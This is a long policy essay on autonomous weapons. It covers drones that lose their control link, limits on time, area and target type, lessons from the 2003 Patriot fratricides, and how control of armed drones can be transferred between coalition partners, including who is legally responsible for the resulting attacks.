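The US Department of Defense gives stricter advice in its 2021 safety guide. Under design safety precept 14 (DSP-14), software should select and engage only targets that an authorised person has predefined. After an unexpected communications problem, an armed uncrewed system should attack only what an operator selected beforehand. The 2012 rule covers only semi-autonomous weapons, but this advice is broader. The guide also recommends an expiry time for each permission to attack, so a weapon might have to hold its fire even with the chosen target in view.

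The guide's precept on weapons release, operational safety precept 8 (OSP-8), is harder to reconcile with this. It lets software consent to a shot under preset criteria, which can include a location or a time, so on its own it could be read to allow attacks on "any tank in this valley before noon". DSP-14 would rule that out after link loss, at least if "specific target group" has the same meaning as in the 2023 directive, which counts a particular formation of tanks as a group but not a model of tank. DSP-14 should take priority here because it deals directly with communications failure.

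The guide is only advice, and it is now partly out of date. Both precepts cite paragraphs of the 2012 directive for the conditions on firing, and one of those paragraphs contains the deleted sentence, whose rule is not in the current directive.

Britain takes a more flexible approach. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand, so losing the link does not by itself make an attack unacceptable. This policy suits a wider range of weapons, but compliance is much harder to test. An engineer can check whether a drone attacks something its operator never selected, but whether human involvement was appropriate to the context is a matter of judgement.

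### Finishing an attack in Ukraine

Drones that can finish an attack without a link are already in use in Ukraine, according to a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An operator chooses a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the control signal drops out. Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. In July 2025, the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that can follow a moving target.

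Under the US definitions, a drone used this way is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target vehicle. The success rates suggest that letting drones finish attacks after losing contact can recover much of the effectiveness lost to jamming. They do not measure how often a drone hit something other than its chosen target, which is needed to judge whether the operator's choice determined what the drone hit.

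That choice becomes less reliable if the weapon loses sight of the target. Suppose a drone that has lost its link is following a truck that can travel at 40 km/h. The truck disappears under some trees, and similar trucks are scattered at random, with an average of one per five square kilometres. After 30 seconds, the truck could be anywhere within about 330 metres, and there is a 7% chance that at least one other truck is in that circle. After three minutes, the radius is two kilometres and the chance is 92%. These figures are invented, and roads would restrict where the truck could go. But if the drone picks up a truck after three minutes and attacks it, the software has probably had to choose between several trucks, even though the log still shows a target that a person selected.

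A missile that locks on after launch needs no link to its operator. It flies to an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds there. The Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous if procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator therefore has to predict what will be there at that point, and a prediction two minutes ahead is much more reliable than one two hours ahead.

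### When an air-defence battery is cut off

Long before armed drones existed, armies had to decide what an isolated unit may shoot at. US Army doctrine describes three ways to control an air-defence battery. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralised control, the battery chooses its own targets within the rules, and headquarters intervenes mainly to protect friendly aircraft or stop several batteries from firing at the same target. The third is autonomous operation, which begins when a battery loses contact with all higher headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility for what it attacks.

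That commander must still follow the rules of engagement, which set out when the unit may use force, and any standing orders about lost communications. These orders can include a weapons control status, which limits what the unit may attack while it is cut off. At "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. At "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and at "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order.

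This is a precedent for letting an isolated weapon keep fighting, but the battery's commander gains authority just as they lose information. Armies accept this because an incoming missile may hit before the radio is repaired, and because the authority passes to a person who can question what the computer displays, although serious errors can still happen with a person in charge.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed its two crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links. The Patriot crew that fired therefore lacked the wider picture of aircraft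 in the area.

The operators saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The inquiry concluded that the battery's autonomous operation contributed to the accident, because a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Isolation removed one of the best chances to catch the misidentification, though it did not cause it. Other factors included the computer's overly broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably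 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found problems with identifying friendly aircraft, sharing information between units and the system's largely automatic operation. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties with some 60 Patriot batteries deployed. The batteries might therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

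The Tornado crew died even though the battery still had a radio relay and people at its controls, and an uncrewed weapon with no link has neither. The accident also weakens the case for the most intuitive exception to a ban on new targets, defence against incoming missiles, because the battery mistook the Tornado for a missile.

### The case for deciding beforehand

If nobody can supervise a weapon during an attack, perhaps people can do the necessary thinking earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders set out before deployment what an autonomous system may do later. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. The argument can be put as five premises:

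1. Some operations are too fast for a person to follow, and others are so slow that nobody can stay alert.
2. A decision to use lethal force requires careful deliberation, which training cannot speed up.
3. People can deliberate beforehand with experts, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones.
4. A decision made beforehand can still carry authority when the person who made it can no longer take part, as in medicine.
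5. If commanders know the system well enough to be confident that it can identify legitimate targets, and others will hold them accountable for deploying it, they are responsible for what it does.

If all five are true, a person can be responsible for an attack they could not supervise. Devitt is mainly concerned with the speed of operations, but the argument also applies to a weapon that has lost its link, since its commander can't take part either.

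The first three premises are plausible. The fourth is weaker, because a patient decides about their own body, whereas the people a weapon might kill have not agreed to anything. A doctor who reads a patient's directive can also see the patient, and may notice that the directive does not fit the situation. A weapon that has lost contact has to apply its directive without a person there to make that check.

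Devitt's own conditions for moral responsibility create a problem for the fifth premise. She accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. A commander who signs a directive may therefore be responsible for what goes according to plan but not for surprises, and handling surprises is much of the reason for having a link. Devitt offers a method for preparing such directives but does not claim to settle this problem, and she leaves the legal and ethical limits to be worked out for each deployment.

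Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reach a similar position from military practice. They start from mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. They criticise the more common idea of "meaningful human control" for assuming a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They argue that the person's role moves from control to command as machines take on more.

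Commander's intent is a better precedent than medicine because armies already use it for units that are out of contact. A commander states the intent of an operation partly so that subordinates can act without further orders. On this view, losing contact is normal in war, and a unit that stopped fighting whenever its radio failed would be useless.

But mission command also includes monitoring the situation and progress, and a commander without a link cannot do that. Human subordinates partly make up for this by monitoring the situation themselves. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge before enemy tanks arrive will leave it standing after finding that the tanks have surrendered and refugees are crossing, because the lieutenant understands why the order was given. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for machines, depending on context. The case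 for prior authorisation depends on how well the machine can recognise when its orders no longer serve their purpose.

### A surrender, a ceasefire and a family

Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack any of six artillery guns in an empty valley during the next two hours. The link fails after ten minutes. The drone can now choose among the guns for another 110 minutes, and nobody can tell it to stop.

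If the crew of one gun raise a white flag, attacking them would be unlawful. The commander may have included a rule against this, but a system trained to recognise guns may not recognise a surrender, and more deliberation beforehand would not fix that. Armies accept the same weakness in the last 20 seconds of flight of a missile fired by a person, but the drone is permitted to start an attack for another hour and 50 minutes.

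A ceasefire is worse in one respect, because no sensor can detect it. If governments have already agreed to stop fighting at noon, the commander can make the drone's permission to attack expire then. If they agree unexpectedly 20 minutes after the link fails, the drone may go on attacking for up to 90 more minutes, and one strike might end the ceasefire. A separate receiver for an authenticated "stop" message would help, since the drone could obey the message without being able to reply. But the jamming that cut the link might block this message too.

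Suppose a family fleeing the fighting shelters beside a gun half an hour after the drone loses contact. The commander judged the attack acceptable because the valley was empty, and that judgement is now wrong. The drone could be programmed to hold its fire whenever it detects people other than the gun crew, or any people at all if it cannot tell them apart. This is easier than recognising a surrender, because the drone does not have to interpret what the people are doing, but it would still miss a family under a tarpaulin.

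Supporters of prior authorisation could fairly reply that people make these mistakes too, as the Patriot losses demonstrate, and a well-tested machine might make fewer. But better recognition would not solve the ceasefire problem, because even a perfectly accurate drone that was out of contact would still attack a legitimate-looking gun after the war had stopped.

They could also point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell, or many kinds of missile, and that commanders have always had to act on predictions. This is a better reply, but it applies only to weapons that resemble shells. A shell lands within a minute or two near a place that somebody chose, whereas the drone in the valley chooses the place and time of its attack, possibly long after the commander's prediction has gone out of date.

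### Limits on time, area and target

The most useful reply is to accept these failures and try to make them rarer. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue for limiting autonomy in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Their main concern is that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. The user must still be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them as the laws of war require.

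One proposal combines three kinds of control. The first limits the weapon itself, including what types of target it can attack, where and for how long it operates, and how it can be deactivated. The second limits the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third allows a person to supervise the weapon and intervene. Losing contact removes the third, along with any means of deactivation that depends on a message. If the weapon is to keep fighting, the remaining limits have to be strict enough to make up for the loss of human supervision.

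The time limit matters most for a weapon that has lost contact. Let T be the number of hours for which a permission to attack remains valid after the link fails. An enemy who jams the link for less than T cannot stop the attack, but a change on the ground may go uncorrected for up to T. If civilians enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that some arrive while the permission is still valid is:

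1 − e^(−T/10)

This chance is 1.7% for a ten-minute permission, 9.5% for one hour and 45% for six hours. The arrival rate is invented, and the formula treats it as constant, although it would change if fighting nearby drove people out of their homes. Still, the example shows why no single time limit suits every weapon. In a stretch of sea where a civilian boat appears on average once every 100 hours, the chance for a six-hour permission is 5.8%, which is lower than for a one-hour permission in the valley.

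A limit on area keeps the weapon in the place the commander assessed. If one of the guns moves next to a school outside the boundary, the drone must not attack the gun. But civilians can still enter the area, so a commander who wants a long time limit needs either a way to keep them out or an area where they are very unlikely to go.

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target can exclude the hardest decisions. A drone that attacks only unoccupied radars will rarely have to recognise a surrender. Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns may require additional constraints, especially for weapons used against people. But such a limit works only if the software identifies the target type correctly. A Patriot limited to attacking anti-radiation missiles would still have shot down the Tornado, because it misidentified the aircraft as one.

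The drones in Bondar's account are useful under jamming because they can finish an attack on a target that an operator has chosen. A force can have that advantage without letting weapons choose new targets after contact ends. It would give up the targets that appear later, and in some battles that could be a heavy loss. The main objection to strict limits is that an enemy with fewer scruples will ignore them and win. That would be a serious problem if a weapon had to search freely to be useful under jamming.

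A defensible rule is that losing contact must never expand what a weapon is allowed to attack, so that jamming cannot release it from its restrictions. A weapon may finish an attack on a target that a person selected, as long as it has tracked that target without a break and the permission has not expired. If it loses track of the target, the attack ends, even if something very similar appears a minute later.

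A defensive weapon may need an exception for incoming missiles, since the people it protects could die if it holds fire. The commander should grant the exception before the link fails, for a short time and a small area, and only where friendly and civilian aircraft have been routed elsewhere. After the Tornado shootdown, it would be reckless to rely on the computer alone to tell aircraft from missiles.

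## Transferring control to a coalition partner

When a weapon loses contact, only the rules of the force that launched it apply. If that force transfers the weapon to an ally, a second set of rules applies, because the ally's operators answer to a different government, although they may have the same training and the same model of control station. An attack that was permitted just before the transfer may be forbidden just after it.

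### What a nation lends and what it keeps

Governments lend forces to allied commanders in degrees. NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for conducting operations, reserves full command for a force's own nation. A foreign commander receives one of the lesser degrees:

| Degree of authority | What the holder may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | Nothing, but it "exists only within national services" |
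| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy and reassign units, delegate authority | Administration |
| Operational control | Direct forces in specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place | Using parts of a unit separately, administration, logistics |
| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually locally, to carry out an assigned task | Choosing the mission |

Operational control mainly concerns what a unit is sent to do, rather than who steers its aircraft. A foreign commander with operational control of a drone squadron can decide which road it watches tonight while the squadron's own crews continue to fly. Conversely, an allied operator could fly a drone for an hour while the nation that owns it still decides what the flight is for. An agreement to "transfer control" therefore has to specify both who sets the mission and who operates the aircraft.

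A nation formally hands over control through a transfer of authority, which gives an allied commander a stated degree of authority under conditions the nation sets. NATO distinguishes this from delegation, which moves authority down a single chain of command rather than from one chain to another. Nobody can delegate more authority than they received, so if a nation lends a drone for surveillance only, nobody in the receiving chain can authorise a strike with it. The lending nation could enforce this by locking the drone's weapons before the transfer.

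The limit on splitting units matters more for drones than for infantry. If a nation places four drones and their crews under an ally's operational control, the ally cannot give one of the drones to its own operators without a separate agreement.

*JP 3-16*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's publication on multinational operations, describes at least two chains of command for any force in a coalition, one national and one multinational. The president keeps national command of US forces and can end their participation at any time. A foreign commander with operational or tactical control over US troops cannot discipline them.

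These arrangements have worked in war. On 17 January 1991, the day the air campaign against Iraq began, France placed a light armoured division under the operational control of an American general, Gary Luck. Six days later, Luck placed a US airborne brigade under the operational control of the French division's commander, Bernard Janvier. Janvier later wrote that 4,200 Americans had served under his orders. Most of them returned to American control shortly after the division captured its objective.

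Those soldiers brought their own officers, and weapons they already knew how to use. When an ally's operator takes over a drone, the people who know it best may stay behind.

### Caveats and the red card

A nation can lend its forces and still forbid certain uses of them, a restriction NATO calls a caveat. A caveat may limit where the forces can go or how far they can follow the coalition's agreed rules of engagement. For example, a government might let its aircraft attack vehicles but not buildings, or keep them out of one province. The receiving commander needs to know the caveats before planning.

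In coalition air campaigns, a person enforces each country's limits on the use of its forces. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how a US headquarters assigns targets to jets from several countries, but each country's "red card holder" team must approve a target before that country's jet strikes it. The practice developed over about two decades of air operations by NATO and US-led groups. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, legal and intelligence experts support each red card holder, whose job is to keep the country's forces within its national mandate. Modu, a Royal Air Force lawyer, wrote about her work at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, where she advised the officers to whom Britain had delegated this kind of authority. The British staff there controlled British air operations over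 Iraq and Syria.

With a crewed jet, the aircraft, the pilot and the red card holder, who can veto a strike, all belong to one country. A transferred drone may belong to one country and have an operator from another, so both may want a veto. This is workable if each country can only stop an attack, but dangerous if either country's approval is enough to start one, because a commander refused by one country could then ask the other.

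An autonomous weapon may select and attack a target before a lawyer can review the strike, which would make a veto over each strike of little use to the red card holder. The holder therefore has to review the permission to search for targets, including its limits on area, time and target type, before the search begins.

### Compatible equipment is not enough

NATO's STANAG 4586 standardizes the interfaces that let one country's control station operate another country's drone. The technical volume behind it, AEP-84 (NATO, 2017), states that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". AEP-84 does not specify how proficient operators must be. It also assumes that the countries already have an operating concept for the levels of interoperability at which an outside unit operates the aircraft or its sensors, and does not supply one.

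A control station can meet the standard and still be useless to an ally for several reasons, one of which is encryption. A military control link needs matching cryptographic keys at both ends, and governments guard these closely. The United States generally requires a bilateral security agreement before it supplies its most secure communications equipment to a partner. India did not sign one until 2018, years after it had begun flying US-built patrol aircraft. Even with an agreement, someone has to load the right key into the right station before the handover and cancel it once the ally returns the aircraft. If the lending nation forgets to cancel the key, the ally can still command the aircraft.

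Classified information is harder to share than keys, which can be shared for a day, because it cannot be taken back. In Afghanistan, a US Army liaison team had to bridge gaps between four separate classified networks, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One was meant to serve the whole coalition, but nations' reluctance to share information delayed its introduction.

The evidence against a target may come from an informant whom the lending nation will not identify. The receiving officer then sees a marked building and is told that it is a command post. Allies routinely rely on such assurances, and refusing every one would make coalition warfare nearly impossible. But the officer who gives the final approval should at least know how old the evidence is, how confident the lending nation is in it, and what would prove it wrong. If the lending nation cannot share this information, it should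 keep the decision about that target or drop the target.

Mismatched software versions are probably a more common problem. Even within one air force, a crew that had not set up its control station properly for a Reaper has put the aircraft into reverse thrust. Two countries that update their software on different schedules have more chances to make this kind of mistake. A field that means "weapon enabled" in one version might mean "weapon loaded" in the next. The countries should test the exact pair of versions they intend to use, and the aircraft should reject any station whose version has not been approved for use with its own.

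Part of training is making sure that allies use terms the same way. The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues includes questions about whether all parties define "autonomy", "degree of autonomy" and "wartime status" the same way. It also includes a question about whether cultural biases in training data might affect a system when it passes between allies. For instance, a recognition program trained mostly on the lending nation's vehicles could perform worse on the receiving nation's. Its errors could endanger the receiving nation's troops, who are likely to be the ones beneath the weapon.

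### Different rules, treaties and weapons reviews

Allies may disagree about when to fire even if their equipment works perfectly. Some countries let their forces shoot at someone who shows an intent to attack, while others require an attack to be imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that neighbouring forces may fire on each other if they do not know each other's rules of engagement.

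US forces under a foreign commander's operational or tactical control follow the coalition's rules of engagement if the US defence secretary has authorised it, and they keep their own right of self-defence. If the coalition's rules seem to conflict with that right, US forces refer the question up the US chain of command and follow US rules until they get an answer. This works for a US crew, who take their national rules with them, but it does not settle which rules apply when a US aircraft has an Australian operator. The safest interim rule would be to allow only what both countries' rules permit.

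Treaties can create lasting differences in what coalition partners may do with the same weapon. Britain and Australia have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, but the United States has not. The convention lets members fight alongside non-members, but a member may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. An American drone carrying cluster munitions could therefore fly in the same operation as a British drone, but a British operator who took control of the American drone could not release them. Membership can also change, as it did when Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, so planners need a current list of each partner's obligations.

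A less familiar question is whether a state whose operator borrows an ally's autonomous weapon for an hour has "adopted" it and must therefore review its legality. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires members that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are members. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

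A borrower should complete its own review of the weapon before the operation, even for a short loan. The review should cover each autonomous mode the borrower might use, and the lender should lock any mode the borrower has not reviewed. One could argue that a short loan does not require this and that the lender's review is enough. The more cautious reading is better because the lender reviewed the weapon against its own obligations, which may be looser than the borrower's. The borrower will also be the one using the weapon, which can do as much harm during a short loan as during a long one.

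### What allies have actually transferred

The clearest public example of a transfer between nations involved Australia and the United Kingdom, which belong to the AUKUS defence partnership with the United States. During Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, an operating centre in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine in British waters more than 10,000 miles away, according to the Royal Navy (2025). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that Australia then transferred mission control back to the UK from Jervis Bay. Neither account mentions a weapon, how long Australia had control, or what happened to the submarine's orders when the controller changed.

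The Australian department also reported that the AUKUS partners had remotely controlled one another's uncrewed systems in October 2024. That trial, off Australia's east coast, involved about 30 uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles, and the Royal Navy (2024) described one of its purposes as proving that the three navies could control one another's equipment. The Department of Defense wrote less specifically of "jointly" operating systems and sharing data, which could mean flying an ally's drone or only viewing its imagery. In a separate account, the Royal Navy (2024) reported that uncrewed aircraft dropped 3D-printed mock bombs at an exercise in Portugal the same year and that the partners shared responsibility for mission plans, but it did not report one country's operator releasing another country's bomb.

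The MQ-28 trials in Australia did not transfer control between allies. In a demonstration announced in June 2025, a single operator aboard an Australian E-7A took control of two MQ-28s and flew them against an airborne target, according to Janes, which cited an Australian government statement. Boeing (2025), the manufacturer, added that the operator controlled a third, digital aircraft, and judged that the trial had validated a key interoperability requirement. The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop the software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing, RAAF demonstrate airborne control of multiple MQ-28 drones* (2025). But the aircraft did not pass to an American operator. The live missile shot that December, described earlier, tested how to divide control and engagement authority between aircraft, not how to transfer them between governments.

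Two events in 2026 involved only data sharing. In August, 24 nations at the Baltic Trust exercise in Latvia connected sensors, jammers and command systems through a common protocol, as Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* describes. In September, US Navy personnel sent a mission plan to an MQ-20 drone, which carried it out, according to Ceder (2026).

| Trial | Participants | What moved |
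|---|---|---|
| Jervis Bay, October 2024 | Australia, UK, US | Remote control of one another's uncrewed systems |
| MQ-28 and E-7A, announced June 2025 | Australia | Control of two aircraft, within one country |
| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | Australia, UK | Mission control of a submarine, with no weapon reported |
| Baltic Trust, August 2026 | 24 nations | Sensor and command data |
| Gray Flag, September 2026 | US Navy | A mission plan |

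US officials have said they want the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps to be able to pass control of uncrewed combat aircraft to one another in flight. That would be useful practice for transfers between allies, because the services have separate equipment and habits. But it would not test the hardest part of an allied transfer, because all three services answer to the same president and are bound by the same treaties.

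AUKUS may get closer to transferring control between partners. Its plans for 2026 include common command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomy and a shared test environment, according to the Royal Navy (2026). The UK Defence Journal reports that the planned experiments will support maritime strike missions. A strike trial would be far more informative if the partners deliberately gave conflicting rules to the operators handing over and receiving control.

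The British and American memorandum on Reapers, which covers combined launch and recovery, may be the closest that coalition partners come to routinely transferring control of an armed aircraft. Even under this arrangement, a launch crew has little reason to choose a target.

### Three targets and a bridge too many

Suppose nation A's armed drone is circling a valley at 14:00, and A is about to transfer control of it to nation B, whose troops are moving in. At noon, A's commander approved attacks on a rocket launcher in an orchard, a fuel truck and a road bridge. A's rules also let the drone's software attack any other launcher it finds in the valley. B's government forbids attacks on bridges that civilians use.

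| Permission on the aircraft | Position under B's rules | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher, until 16:00 | Allowed if a B officer approves | B reviews the evidence and reapproves |
| Fuel truck, if "low" civilian harm is expected | Allowed, but B defines "low" more strictly | Translate the condition, then reapprove |
| Road bridge, until 16:00 | Forbidden | Cancel |
| Any other launcher that the software finds | B has not reviewed this mode | Cancel and lock the mode |

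Translation is the easiest of these to get wrong because both sides may think they understand the words. If "low" means up to five expected civilian casualties to A and none to B, copying the word changes B's rules without either side noticing. Similarly, if the valley's clocks are three hours ahead of UTC and B's station reads A's expiry time of "16:00" as UTC, the permission to attack the launcher will last three hours too long.

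The steps should run in this order:

1. A sends B the list of permissions, with the evidence and conditions for each.
2. B's red card holder accepts, rewrites or rejects each one, while A still has control.
3. A suspends every permission, and the drone confirms that its weapons are safe.
4. A deletes the permissions from the drone, which reports back that none remain.
5. B takes over the flying and the sensors.
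6. A B officer with engagement authority issues new permissions.

The review is the slow part. If it takes 40 minutes and B does it before step 3, the gap during which the drone cannot fire might last only a minute or two. If B starts the review only after taking control, the gap lasts at least 40 minutes, and B's troops may be under rocket fire for all of it.

Starting from an empty list and reissuing the permitted targets is worth the extra trouble. Deleting only the bridge from A's list would be quicker, but a single lost message would leave the forbidden target active. Suppose A has approved 20 targets, B forbids one, and each message has a 2% chance of being lost (an invented figure). Deleting the forbidden target leaves a 2% chance that the drone may still attack it. Clearing the list and reissuing the other 19 removes that risk, but leaves a 32% chance that at least one permitted target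 is missing. B can spot a missing target and send it again, but may not discover that a forbidden target is still on the list until the drone attacks it.

B might object that A could destroy the bridge at 13:55 and then hand over control. A would be within its rights if the bridge is a lawful target and B's ban is only a national policy. But B's troops may still need the bridge an hour later, and a coalition will not last long if partners rush to attack whatever the next controller would forbid. A should therefore tell B about any attack it plans to make just before a transfer.

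### If B does not answer

The aircraft needs a response for each stage at which B might go silent, and in none of them should silence count as approval.

If B has not accepted the aircraft, A keeps control, and A's commander can renew the permissions A suspended. The aircraft should not restore them automatically when a timer runs out, because B's troops may already have entered the valley on the understanding that A had stopped attacking. A should check where those troops are before renewing the permissions.

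If B's operator has taken control but the red card holder has not answered, the operator can fly the drone and use its camera but cannot fire. With 90 minutes of fuel, a 40-minute flight to A's base and 10 minutes in reserve, the drone can wait 40 minutes for an answer before it must leave. If both operators are unreachable, the drone should keep its weapons disabled and fly to a recovery point that both countries agreed on beforehand. A's own base is usually the best choice, because B's may lack both permission to receive an armed foreign aircraft and staff who can make its missiles safe.

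This caution can lead to deaths in B's force if the launcher fires before B's lawyer has finished the review. B can reduce that risk by reviewing early and by naming a deputy who can answer when the red card holder is away. It can also ask A to keep control and attack the launcher under A's own authority. Treating silence as consent would save time too, but an enemy could then jam B's refusal and the attack would go ahead.

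Someone also has to settle disagreements between the operators. In a coalition with a lead nation, a commander above both may be able to. What the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a parallel command structure has no single commander, and the Joint Chiefs advise avoiding it if possible. A coalition that uses one anyway should decide beforehand who controls the aircraft in a dispute.

### Which state is responsible?

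Suppose A's deletion fails, B takes over, and at 14:20 the drone attacks the bridge and kills refugees crossing it. If the attack broke only B's policy on bridges, it was a serious failure but not necessarily a breach of international law. But if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage, the attack was unlawful for both countries.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A state is normally responsible for the conduct of its own organs, which include its armed forces. When one state places an organ at another's disposal, Article 6 attributes the organ's conduct to the borrowing state if the organ is exercising that state's governmental authority. The Commission's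 commentary adds that the organ must act under the borrower's exclusive direction and control, and not on the lender's instructions.

Because a drone is equipment rather than a state organ, Article 6 does not apply if A lends only the machine and B's own soldiers operate it. B is then responsible for its soldiers in the ordinary way. The article is relevant if A's crew stays at the controls and takes orders from B.

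On a strict reading, such a crew would rarely meet the test. A keeps full command, can discipline and recall the crew, and imposes its caveats, so B's control is not exclusive and the crew's conduct remains A's. On a narrower reading, the test is who controlled the particular act. If B alone ordered the attack and A had no part in it, the attack is B's, even though A still pays the crew and could have recalled them. The strict reading fits the commentary's wording better. The narrower one avoids making a state responsible for an attack it knew nothing about, though A would have little ground to object to being held responsible if it kept a veto and did not use it.

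A country that keeps a recall switch on a drone crewed by its own people has a weaker case for saying that the ally was responsible for an attack, which gives governments an incentive to give up the switch. They should keep it anyway, because being able to stop a bad attack matters more than being able to deny responsibility for it.

Responsibility is harder to assign for the surviving permission to attack the bridge, because no officer from B chose the target. B could argue that A's commander approved the attack and A's staff failed to delete the permission. A could reply that B accepted an armed drone without checking its list, and that only B's operator could have stopped the attack. Both arguments are correct but incomplete. Under the Commission's articles, conduct includes failing to act, and several states can be responsible for the same wrongful act. The most convincing conclusion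 is that both are responsible, A for leaving the permission in place and B for taking control without making sure it had been deleted.

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility covers a state that helps another break international law. Suppose state A hands over a drone to state B without error, and B then deliberately attacks a crossing point used by refugees. A is responsible for having supplied the drone if it knew the circumstances of the attack and the attack would also have been wrongful if A had carried it out.

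That depends partly on whether knowledge is enough. The text mentions only knowledge, but the commentary says the helper must also have meant to facilitate the wrongful act. If intent is necessary, A could hand over the drone knowing that B might misuse it, and escape responsibility because it wanted only to watch the valley. Critics of that reading argue that knowledge, or near-certainty, is enough, since otherwise a state could supply weapons for attacks it fully expected and avoid responsibility by claiming a better motive. The International Committee of the Red Cross also reads the Geneva Conventions' duty to "ensure respect" for their rules as forbidding help where violations of those rules are expected, although some governments, including the United States, reject a duty that broad.

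The second condition leaves a gap when the partners have joined different treaties. If B's operator releases cluster munitions from A's drone, and only B has joined the convention banning them, B has broken the treaty. Article 16 does not make A responsible, even if A knew what B would do, because the release would not have been unlawful for A.

A and B can agree beforehand who will investigate an attack and who will pay compensation. The agreement would prevent a dispute between them, but it would not bind the state whose citizens were on the bridge.

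## Who answers for actions before, during and after a transfer

A country can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if nobody works out which of its soldiers made the mistake. But courts and disciplinary boards deal with individuals, and a handover can give each person involved a good reason to blame someone else.

The usual safeguard is continuity of accountability, the requirement that an identified person answers for the system at every moment of its use. Stumborg and colleagues extend this requirement to every component of the system, and say the accountable person must understand how the component works, which of its functions are autonomous and what the risks are. They also report that the US Department of Defense wants to assemble sensors and weapons into temporary networks during an operation. This would make the requirement hard to meet, because a commander may learn only at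 the last moment which components are involved.

### A name on the roster

The case for the requirement can be set out as an argument:

1. At every moment, a commander has named someone to answer for the system.
2. That person knows it.
3. That person can affect the outcome.
4. It is therefore fair to hold that person to account for what the system does.

A roster can name an operator for every moment without ensuring that the operator is in control. A duty officer can list an operator as on duty from 14:00 while that operator is still in the canteen. The record will have no gap, but the operator may not know the shift has started and can't control the weapon from there. Even an operator at the controls needs to be told more than "you have it", because the weapon may come with permissions to attack that someone else gave.

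The third premise is more plausible if it counts earlier preparation, and if the penalty depends on how much the person could have done. Without these changes, it seems to conflict with naval practice. The US Navy removed the captain of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald after a 2017 collision that killed seven sailors, although he had been asleep in his cabin. A captain trains the crew on watch and decides when they must wake him, so he can affect the outcome hours or months earlier. An operator who takes over a weapon ten seconds before it strikes has had no such chance. Removing someone from a post also needs less justification than sending them to prison.

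### Ten seconds before impact

Suppose operator A approves an attack on a truck parked in an empty street. Whoever has control of the weapon can cancel the attack until two seconds before impact. Fifty seconds after the approval, control passes to operator B, and at that moment a bus stops beside the truck. B knows about the attack and can see the bus on the screen. Ten seconds after the transfer, the weapon strikes and kills the bus passengers.

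| Person | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | Why the truck was a target, and that the street was empty at the time of approval | Cancel before the transfer, or postpone the transfer until after the strike |
| Operator B | That an attack was under way and a bus had arrived | Refuse control during the attack, or cancel in the first eight seconds |
| Their commander | That crews sometimes change over during attacks | Forbid it |
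| The designer | That the software allows it | Make the software block it |

B has the most to answer for. Stopping an attack takes much less understanding than approving one, and eight seconds should be enough for an operator who is already watching the street. A's approval was reasonable when A gave it, and the arrival of the bus does not change that. But A chose to hand over in the middle of an attack, and answers for that choice unless someone ordered it. The commander and the designer also bear some responsibility, because they had months to prevent such handovers.

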